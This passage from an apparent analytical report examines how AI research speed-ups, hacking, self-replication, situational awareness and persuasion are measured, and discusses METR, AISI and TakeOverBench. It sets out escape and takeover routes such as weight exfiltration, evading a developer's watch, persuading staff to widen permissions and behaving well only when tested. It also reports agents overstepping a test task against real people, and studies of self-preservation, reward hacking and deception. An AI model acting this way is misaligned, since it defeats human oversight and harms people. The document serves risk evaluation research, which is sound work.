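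|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Solve seven open-ended engineering problems, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip | 0 for the starting solution, 1 for a strong expert solution | Best AI agents scored four times as high as experts given two hours; experts were narrowly ahead at eight hours and scored twice as high at 32 |
| MLE-bench | Enter 75 past contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model | Share of contests in which the entry would have won at least a bronze medal | 16.9% for the best agent |
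| PaperBench | Reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, including the code and the experiments | Share of 8,316 small requirements met, marked by an AI judge | 21.0% for the best agent |

The RE-Bench result was the most informative of these because human experts did the same tasks under the same time limits. AI agents worked quickly and tried many things, but they gained less from extra hours than the experts did. This smaller gain was a reason to think the agents couldn't yet carry out a research project on their own.

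The RE-Bench problems take people eight hours, which is shorter than Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of about 12 hours by METR's revised estimate. By early 2026, the best agents on MLE-bench's public leaderboard were winning medals in more than half of the contests. Anthropic has reported that all its own tests of AI research ability were close to saturation.

These benchmarks also leave out much of the work of research. As with METR's time-horizon tasks, someone else has chosen the question and defined success. In RE-Bench and MLE-bench, the model can also measure its progress as it works. Researchers spend much of their time without any of these aids, deciding what to try and whether a surprising result is real.

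### Why a task score is not a speed-up

Even a benchmark made of perfectly realistic tasks would not give the speed-up. Suppose AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest as it was. A project that took one unit of time now takes (1 − f) for the unchanged part and f/s for the accelerated part, so the whole runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup when only part of the work gets faster. If AI speeds up tasks that took 80% of a project's time by a factor of 10 (f = 0.8, s = 10), the whole project runs 3.6 times faster. If those tasks took only half the time (f = 0.5), the project runs 1.8 times faster.

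| Share of the work affected (f) | Twice as fast (s = 2) | Ten times as fast (s = 10) | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

If AI makes half of the work ten times faster, the whole takes about 55% of the original time. Making that half instantaneous would only reduce this to 50%, because the other half takes as long as before. A benchmark made up only of the tasks AI speeds up cannot measure this limit.

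A benchmark score is not s either. Suppose a person would need one day for a task, the AI's own working time is negligible, and checking its result takes a tenth of a day. If the AI fails, the person does the task after all. At a success rate of 50%, the task takes 0.6 days on average, so s is about 1.7. At 90%, it takes 0.2 days, so s is 5. If such tasks make up half of the work, the rise from 50% to 90% takes the whole project from 1.25 times its speed without AI to 1.67 times. Calculating that gain from the benchmark scores also requires knowing how long checking takes and how much of the work the tasks represent.

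The formula assumes that the mix of work stays the same. But researchers who can get code written in minutes will plan projects that need more code and less of the work that is still slow. So the true gain can exceed the formula's estimate for the old mix.

Another reason to measure the speed-up directly is that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it, and a test of whether a model can replace a researcher would not detect this. For example, at f = 0.8 and s = 10, people still do a fifth of the original work, but progress is 3.6 times as fast. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of staff who used its model. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

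### Timing people and asking them

The obvious way to measure a speed-up is to run an experiment. In 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks in their own projects and allowed AI tools on a random half of the tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

This experiment is old by the standards of the field, and its main result provides little evidence about the agents of late 2026. The gap between AI's measured effect and what the developers believed is still relevant, because most later evidence comes from asking people. METR has had difficulty repeating the experiment. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how developers' working habits had begun to undermine timed studies. A developer who runs several agents in parallel no longer spends a definite number of hours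 on one task. Developers also choose which tasks to bring to the study, and if they hold back those they would hate to do without AI, the experiment loses the tasks on which AI helps most.

Surveys avoid these problems but rely on people's own estimates, which may be wrong. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers about the tools of early 2026, the median answer was that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, but METR's *Featured Research* says there are reasons to doubt a change of that size. In a May review, METR raised similar doubts about Anthropic's survey, which had a small sample, coarse questions and a framing that may have influenced the answers.

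Measuring the speedup by counting output is no simpler. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa argues, in a piece summarised in METR's *Notes*, that under standard economic assumptions this implies coding agents alone make an individual researcher more than twice as productive. An eightfold rise in code therefore supports a claim of a somewhat more than twofold productivity gain, because people write more code when it takes less effort, and the additional code is less valuable than the code they would have written anyway.

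### METR's study of Anthropic

METR spent the eleven weeks to 29 October 2026 inside Anthropic, investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, internal surveys, and historical data on how efficiently Anthropic's training methods use computing power. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi reproduces the list of what METR could see and notes that Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

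Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

The figure that outsiders can best inspect comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

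Since 1.9 is one growth rate divided by another, it depends on the earlier rate as much as on the recent one. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 afterwards. If Anthropic's earliest models were better than their scores showed, the earlier rate would be lower and the ratio larger. If the scores just before October 2025 were too low, and the earlier rate should have been 13, the ratio would fall to about 1.5. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this figure is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

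Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5, the technical document published with the model. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended in July, August–September and September–October respectively. Anthropic finished training about two more models during the eleven weeks METR spent on one assessment.

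METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress runs at twice the old rate, 80% of the increase would be due to AI, which amounts to a speed-up of about 1.8 times. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Anthropic's staff reported far higher numbers in informal Slack polls. Users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity gains don't mean the whole company speeds up by the same amount.

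The two numbers are compatible, though. In the formula above, a twelvefold gain on a little under half of the work gives an overall speed-up of 1.8. The staff could be right about the tasks they had in mind, and METR could be right about the company as a whole. That doesn't confirm either figure, since some value of f would reconcile almost any pair.

METR gives three reasons its estimate could be too high. It may have underweighted causes other than AI, AECI favours tasks whose results are easy to verify, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, automating more research tasks could add to the pace, and AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

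Readers can't weigh most of these points themselves. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. Much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. METR concedes that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

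Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

The evidence for some acceleration is fairly good, since the benchmark data, the interviews and the company's own view agree on it. Its size is much less certain. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is more useful than the estimate of 1.9, because the confidence interval around 1.9 covers only the noise in one index, not doubts about the index itself.

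### Do computing power and experiments set a limit?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute kept growing, but not at a rate that would explain why progress sped up.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much AI contributed. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with the leading companies, which is easier than advancing the frontier. That would fit the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together and METR's worry about a slow early period.

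Another possible explanation is the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, and it attributed the acceleration to these models. But they first appeared in 2024, so METR's baseline period already includes much of their effect. They are therefore a better explanation for the general speedup in AI progress than for Anthropic's further speedup after October 2025.

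Whether the speed-up can continue depends on how well AI labour can substitute for experiments. Amdahl's law applies if it substitutes poorly. If AI speeds up half of the work, even unlimited AI labour only doubles the pace. Economists often use another formula, in which progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. With compute fixed, twelve times as much labour then gives about 3.5 times the progress, and more labour always helps. The two formulas give similar results for small gains and very different ones for large gains, so we can't tell from the past year which is closer to the truth.

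In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies' spending on researchers and research compute to try to estimate how well one can substitute for the other. In their baseline analysis the two were good substitutes. When they took into account that useful experiments have to grow with the size of the largest models, the two became complements, and compute would then hold back even a very large AI workforce. Which result applies depends on whether small experiments teach researchers enough about large models, or whether each new generation needs larger experiments that no amount of skilled labour can replace.

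METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would be a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so outsiders cannot judge the part of the report that matters most for forecasts.

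The same doubt applies to the prospect of recursive self-improvement, a self-sustaining feedback loop in which each generation of AI speeds up the creation of the next. Faster research alone is not enough to start such a loop. Suppose each doubling of ability makes research run 1.5 times faster, while the next doubling requires 1.3 times as much research. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next two would take 10.4 and 9 months, and the intervals would keep shrinking. If each doubling instead required 1.7 times as much research, the next two would take 13.6 and 15.4 months, even though AI was making research faster each time.

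thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away and finds no clear bottleneck in the way. That reading treats METR's failure to find a bottleneck as better evidence than METR does. The opposite view, that computing power will soon stop the acceleration, has no better support, and a company planning its safety work would be unwise to count on it.

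### Other measures

Anthropic publishes the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from this trend that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

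The index measures a share of the work, so it is closer to f than to a speed-up. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else stayed the same, research would run only 1.35 times faster. The work that Claude leads therefore could not explain a doubling by itself. This is consistent with Anthropic's staff telling METR that the acceleration comes mainly from AI assisting people. The index may be a better guide to oversight than to speed, because it tracks how much of the research people no longer direct step by step. Its weakness is that Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

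OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate, so a system could meet it while failing often. OpenAI later estimated that in October its agents still failed most tasks of four to eight hours. A system that sometimes finishes a three-day task is useful, but the milestone gives little idea of how much faster OpenAI's research runs.

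Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested the whole research process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, before the papers were public. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the original papers then judged the agents' two results and rejected both. Two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the outcome matches METR's finding that agents' judgement lags behind their programming, and it shows how an agent could do well on every task in RE-Bench without producing research that experts would accept.

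This is consistent with METR's estimate. Agents can double the pace of a company in which experts choose the questions and discard the bad answers, even though experts reject the research those agents do independently. But it suggests that the acceleration would be different in kind if the agents' judgement caught up, because people would no longer be the slow part of the process.

Some measures use no company data. METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush have looked at public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models have raised the rate of discovery. METR has also sorted the contributions of people and agents to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Anyone can check such records, which is their main advantage over the Anthropic study. But they may not show what happens inside companies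 with stronger models and far more computing power.

### When the measure becomes a target

AI companies want models that can do AI research, whereas most worries about Goodhart's law concern people who want a high score and don't care about the ability it measures. OpenAI has said that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company that trains its models on thousands of research problems will raise their scores on research benchmarks and also get models that do more of its research. These benchmarks can therefore keep tracking research ability even under heavy optimisation, in which case the danger rises with the scores.

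This makes the measure more trustworthy as a warning than, for example, a benchmark that companies pursue for publicity. It also means that sceptics can't use the usual Goodhart's law objection to dismiss a rising score as the product of training for the test, because such training is one way the danger could arise.

Benchmark scores can still rise without a matching improvement in AI research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's. He considers these skills more important for a feedback loop, so he would watch Anthropic's index most closely. But companies train most easily on tasks a program can check, which include many coding tasks, so this mix also leaves Anthropic's index more exposed to training that raises coding scores without improving the choice of experiments.

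A company also has reasons to want the published number to be higher or lower than the truth. Anthropic was preparing to go public in the month METR's report appeared, and investors may like to hear that a company is progressing twice as fast. But a high number can also trigger obligations under safety policies. METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

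Publishing the evidence is the usual way to address such doubts, but McCandlish defended the redactions partly on commercial grounds and partly because a precise account of what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This argument serves Anthropic's interests, but it has some merit, because a method that doubles one company's pace could do the same for a competitor. It applies much less to sharing the evidence confidentially with governments or additional outside reviewers, and thezvi suggests that Congress should ask to see the full report.

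## Tests of network attack, self-replication, situational awareness and persuasion

An AI system doing research inside a company already has computers and accounts. A system that escaped would have to get these for itself, and one that stayed inside would have to persuade people to give it more. Researchers have built tests for several of the abilities involved: breaking into networks, copying a model to new machines, recognising a test, and changing people's minds.

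### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level challenge. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

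Real attacks combine many such feats, so AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking all of it over. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to finish. It limits each attempt to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and records how many steps the model completes. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, later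 finished in 1 of 10. That result matters despite the low success rate because Moonshot has since published the model's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run it.

Ten attempts are too few to rank models. The 95% confidence interval around 3 in 10 runs from about 7% to 65%, and the one around 6 in 10 from 26% to 88%. Small differences in how often a model succeeds at each step also produce large differences in how often it completes the attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent of each other, a model would need to succeed on 96.3% of steps to finish 30% of its attempts, and on 98.4% to finish 60%. A model that succeeded on 93% of steps would still finish about one attempt in ten, but it would fail ten attempts in a row about a third of the time. A tester who saw only those failures might conclude that the model couldn't carry out the attack at all.

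The fixed order of the steps can also hide a model's abilities. AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, focuses on the computers that control industrial equipment, but a model must first get through ordinary office systems. Mythos Preview got stuck in those systems in April, so its failure gave little evidence about whether it could attack the control computers. A month later, the newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

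In both ranges, the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and there is no penalty for setting off a security alert. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

AISI also estimates a time horizon for hacking, using separate and mostly shorter tasks. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above that trend. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take experts more than eight hours. AISI can still calculate a horizon only because it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the limit on the ranges. Without that limit, success rates would be too high. Keeping the limit constant makes successive models comparable, but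 it understates what they can do, so a horizon measured this way can't support a rule-out argument.

### A harder network without a security team

In December 2026 AISI published results from a new range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The designers of the earlier ranges had planted one, so there was always a path to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took control in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

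AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, the fastest in a little over five hours. The range had taken five months to design and build, and it was solved the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The test supported a rule-out argument for older models, but the newest saturated it, so it could not measure the limits of their ability.

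AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the model could all improve them. But this lower bound applies only to networks like the one tested. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the network was easier to attack than a real target. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to its alerts. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, which is right for a test of ability but means that the public versions would not behave the same way.

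The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that helped review the range's security, made the same distinction. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the result was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. That matters once a system has escaped, because it could choose its victims and look for machines that nobody watches. To escape, though, it would first have to get past its own developer, which has more reason than most companies to be watching.

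AISI said in the spring that it would add active defenders to its ranges, and their absence is the gap most worth closing. The consulting firm Booz Allen has tested models against a defended network, and only Claude Mythos reached the end. Booz Allen scored the models' progress from traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors, which is a sensible precaution because models have cheated on hacking tests. However, the models worked without any supporting software, and The Next Web's headline was *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, so a ranking of bare models is a poor guide to what the same models can do with tools.

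### Copying itself to new machines

After breaking into a computer, a model still needs a way to keep running on it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) divides self-replication into two parts: exfiltration, in which the model steals its own weights and copies them to an outside server, and adaptation, in which it copes with its new surroundings. In an escape, both come after the break-out and before any attempt to gather larger resources.

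RepliBench, which Black and colleagues at AISI published in 2025, separately tests the components of self-replication, such as obtaining computing power. They found that the models of the time fell short of what replication would require. In the same year, Pan and colleagues used fewer but more complete scenarios and reported that AI systems could copy themselves without human help. Uuk and colleagues point out that neither study had a model replicate and sustain itself against realistic challenges, including finding resources, avoiding detection and expanding to more machines.

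Component scores are hard to translate into a chance of successful replication. The best published RepliBench score is 68%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If replication took five independent steps and a model completed each one 68% of the time, about one attempt in seven would succeed. The actual rate would be higher if the model could retry failed steps unnoticed, and lower if it always failed one unavoidable step, which would not be visible in an average score.

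Both studies also tested models from early 2025 or before. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% success rate on tasks of about an hour, while METR's lowest estimate of the task length at which GPT-5.6 Sol has the same success rate is 11.3 hours. The finding that models fell short was reassuring about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it does not support claims about the models of late 2026.

### Knowing what it is and where it is

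Situational awareness is useful on every route to takeover. A system that can tell a test from real use can behave well only in the test, and one that knows how its company runs it can work out what the company would notice. Uuk and colleagues divide situational awareness into three parts, following Laine and colleagues, who built the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024. The model has to know facts about itself, draw sensible inferences about its situation, and act on both. A test may therefore include a direct question, such as what kind of system the model is, or an exchange that the model must classify as an evaluation or a real conversation. The score is the share of correct answers.

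A model can answer the plain questions from memory, because the web contains a lot of text about language models and developers train their models to name themselves correctly when users ask. A model that gives its maker's name may be repeating a sentence it has learned without understanding that the sentence describes itself. Tests of whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated have the same weakness. If the questions come from a public benchmark, the model may have seen them in training, a problem known as contamination. Uuk and colleagues rated a study of test recognition by Needham and colleagues as insufficient for this reason. They also note that scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, so the dataset may partly measure general knowledge.

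Researchers avoid this problem by testing for things that no training text could contain. Phuong and colleagues (2025) placed models in a constrained environment where memorised facts were little help, and the models failed. Uuk and colleagues rate this study's method the highest of any in the evidence they reviewed.

If the worry is that a model will underperform on a dangerous-capability test, it doesn't matter whether the model recognized the test or remembered the questions, because the score is wrong either way. The difference matters on a new, private test or in real use, where the model has nothing to remember. A score inflated by memory overstates how well the model would handle unfamiliar tasks, which is the ability a takeover would need.

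### Persuading people

A system taking the inside route might have to persuade staff to widen its permissions or leave it running. Uuk and colleagues found two studies of persuasion that met their criteria. Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of how persuasive models are in conversation, and Benton and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could sway people making decisions under time pressure. In both studies, the models did better than the comparison group or baseline. The trial's participants were too similar for its result to generalise easily to other people, and the decision test covers only a small part of persuasion.

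A harder test would ask people to give something up, such as money for a donation, and compare the model with professional fundraisers. Even that would be an ordinary request, whereas an engineer who gets an unusual request from an AI system for access to the company's servers has rules to follow, colleagues to consult and perhaps a reason to be suspicious. Persuasion tests also measure the effect of a conversation, not the trust a system gains by giving a manager good advice for months. The system could use that trust without being an exceptional debater, so a low score on a persuasion test wouldn't rule out the inside route.

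### TakeOverBench

The campaign group PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory have tried to put the scattered tests in one place. Their website, TakeOverBench, matches public benchmarks to the nine dangerous capabilities of Shevlane and colleagues and shows the best score on each. In April 2026 it looked like this:

| Dangerous capability | Benchmark | Best score | Model | Months since last update |
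|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | CyBench | 55% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 |
| Persuasion and manipulation | MakeMeSay | 60% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 |
| Political strategy | ForecastBench | 23% | GPT-5, with a crowd forecast | 7 |
| Weapons: chemical | ChemBench | 66% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 |
| Weapons: biological | Virology Capability Test | 48% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 |
| Long-horizon planning | METR's time horizon | 12% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 |
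| AI development | MLE-bench | 61% | Gemini 3 Pro, in another company's harness | 4 |
| Situational awareness | Situational Awareness Dataset | 85% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 |
| Self-proliferation | RepliBench | 68% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 |
| Deception | None | – | – | – |

The percentages aren't comparable, because a time horizon has no maximum and turning it into a percentage requires an arbitrary end point. Claude Opus 4.5's original time horizon of 289 minutes is 12% of a 40-hour week, which is presumably how the site calculated its figure. A different end point would make the same result look closer to danger or further from it.

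Some benchmarks also only loosely match the capability they are used to measure. ForecastBench measures how well a model predicts events, which is useful in politics but very different from gaining influence over people. Its best entry started from a crowd's forecast, so its score partly reflects the crowd's accuracy. In MakeMeSay, the model has to trick another AI model, not a person, into saying a particular word. TakeOverBench acknowledges that some of its scores may not perfectly reflect the capability in question.

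Age is the more serious defect because an old score is far more likely to be too low than too high. The best current model is unlikely to be worse than the best model of 13 months ago. In the month when TakeOverBench showed 55% for cyber-offence, Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack. TakeOverBench usefully displays the age of each score to encourage new runs, but it also projects future progress from the latest best score, which for self-proliferation dates from early 2025.

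Goodhart's law may partly explain which tests have recent scores. Developers have commercial reasons to do well on tests of AI research and long tasks, so new scores on those tests keep appearing. Few customers want a model that is good at copying itself, so nobody has much reason to inflate or publish a RepliBench score. The pattern isn't perfect, since tests of situational awareness and virology also had fairly recent scores.

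The site also links the capabilities to takeover scenarios. One, in which an AI system improves itself out of human control, lists a single requirement, AI development. Another, in which AI systems in powerful positions collude, lists long-horizon planning, situational awareness and political strategy. These scenarios resemble the research and inside routes. The site doesn't give a level at which any capability would be enough, so a result such as winning medals in 61% of Kaggle contests can't be translated into progress towards a takeover. *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* acknowledges that takeover scenarios have had hardly any scientific analysis. It calls for researchers to work out the scenarios first, then set a red line for each capability in each scenario, and then check whether existing benchmarks can measure it. That is the right order, but for now the site is a list of tests with dates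 rather than a measure of how close a takeover is.

### Nineteen studies and eight properties

Uuk and colleagues assessed the quality of the evidence on the same problem. They identified eight properties in the literature on loss of control that would make an AI system hard to control, and collected 19 studies that test for them. Some studies bear on several properties, so there were 25 study-property pairs. Three of the researchers rated each pair on construct validity, external validity and content validity, which is whether a study covers the whole property. A test of self-knowledge has less construct validity if a model can answer it with memorised facts. A test of persuasion in a single kind of debate has little content validity. For external validity, the raters asked whether a study used a range of models and realistic conditions, and whether a model might have suspected a test.

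Each rating is "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", as decided by the majority. A single "insufficient" rating makes the finding "speculative". Otherwise, two or more "reasonable" ratings make it "highly plausible" if the study found the property, or "highly implausible" if it didn't. Any other combination makes it "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". A second set of rules combines the studies of each property.

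For self-replication, for example, RepliBench and the study by Pan and colleagues both received "reasonable" for construct validity and "caution" for the other two criteria. RepliBench found that models fell short, so it counts as weakly implausible, while the Pan study counts as weakly plausible. Because the two disagree and neither outweighs the other, self-replication is rated "speculative".

| Property | Studies | Verdict | With stricter raters | With more generous raters |
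|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (acting and planning independently) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Self-replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (a wrong goal that fitted the training) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
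| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues conclude from this that loss of control is "weakly plausible". They use the phrase to mean that there is evidence for the properties but it has serious gaps, and they insist that it does not mean a low probability. They did not calculate this conclusion from the eight verdicts, because nobody knows how the properties combine.

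The raters judged seven of the 25 pairs reasonable on construct validity, one on content validity and none on external validity. So researchers are often measuring roughly the right thing, but in one narrow form and under conditions unlike real use. All three raters gave the same score in 60% of cases, and two of the three agreed in nearly all the rest. The table shows how much the labels depend on how strict the raters were.

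The rules for combining studies deserve more doubt than the ratings, because they let a failure to find a capability cancel a demonstration of it. One sound demonstration proves that some model has the capability, while a failure may come from a weaker model or a poor harness, so two studies of different models can both be right. If the rules accounted for this, self-replication would probably count as weakly plausible, and the verdict on situational awareness would look less negative. This objection is weaker for propensities such as self-preservation, because how often the behaviour occurs matters, as well as whether it occurs.

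The review also covers only models released by mid-2025, and its search for studies ended that August. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that weak evidence about those models sets no limit on later ones. The eight properties they chose include neither hacking nor AI research, the two areas in which the evidence changed most during 2026. However, they favoured influential studies, and striking results get more attention than null results, so a complete collection might have supported the case for loss of control even less.

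### How realistic a test can be

Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers may never achieve high external validity in tests of the most dangerous properties. If so, weak evidence would reflect a limit on testing rather than show that a model lacks the ability. They don't argue the point at length, but self-replication is a clear example. If a model succeeded in a fully realistic test, the test would have caused the accident it was meant to predict, because the model would have copied itself to machines without their owners' consent, earned enough to cover its costs and resisted attempts to remove it.

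AISI gave agents in a hacking test access to the internet, because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents used that access to act against real people in ways that went beyond their task. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October, when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened the controls on internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. Restricting internet access makes the tests safer but less realistic.

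The limit on how realistic a test can be is lower for some abilities than for others. Tests of network attack have the most room for improvement, since a tester can put real defenders into a simulated network without endangering anyone. Persuasion is in between. Companies already send their staff fake phishing emails, so a fairly realistic test of a single request is possible, but testing the effect of months of slanted advice would require a company to let its real decisions suffer. Lasting control over an institution is the hardest to test realistically, because a realistic test would cause the harm it is meant to measure.

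Real incidents can provide some of the evidence that these tests lack. Although nobody can repeat the Hugging Face break-in under controlled conditions, it was more realistic than any simulation. Uuk and colleagues recommend monitoring and incident reports for this reason, but add that people might not detect the most severe incidents or recover from them.

The remaining option is to check simple tests against more elaborate simulations. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined 29 tasks into three scores, for misaligned motive, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring. They multiplied the scores, so a model needs all three to get a high product. They ran 13 models through 400 simulated cases, counting a failure whenever the model completed a harmful objective and a monitoring model missed it. The product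 correlated with the failure rate at 0.84. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, which supports the view that a capability score alone is a poor measure of risk.

With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval around that correlation runs from roughly 0.54 to 0.95, and the true uncertainty is larger because five of the models belong to the same Qwen family. Huang and colleagues also built each simulated scenario by combining one motive, one capability and one form of evasion from their own list, and this shared design may explain some of the agreement between score and outcome. A harder test would be whether the score predicts failures in scenarios written by someone else, or in the incidents that AI companies report.

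## FrontierMath: what a mathematics score says about danger

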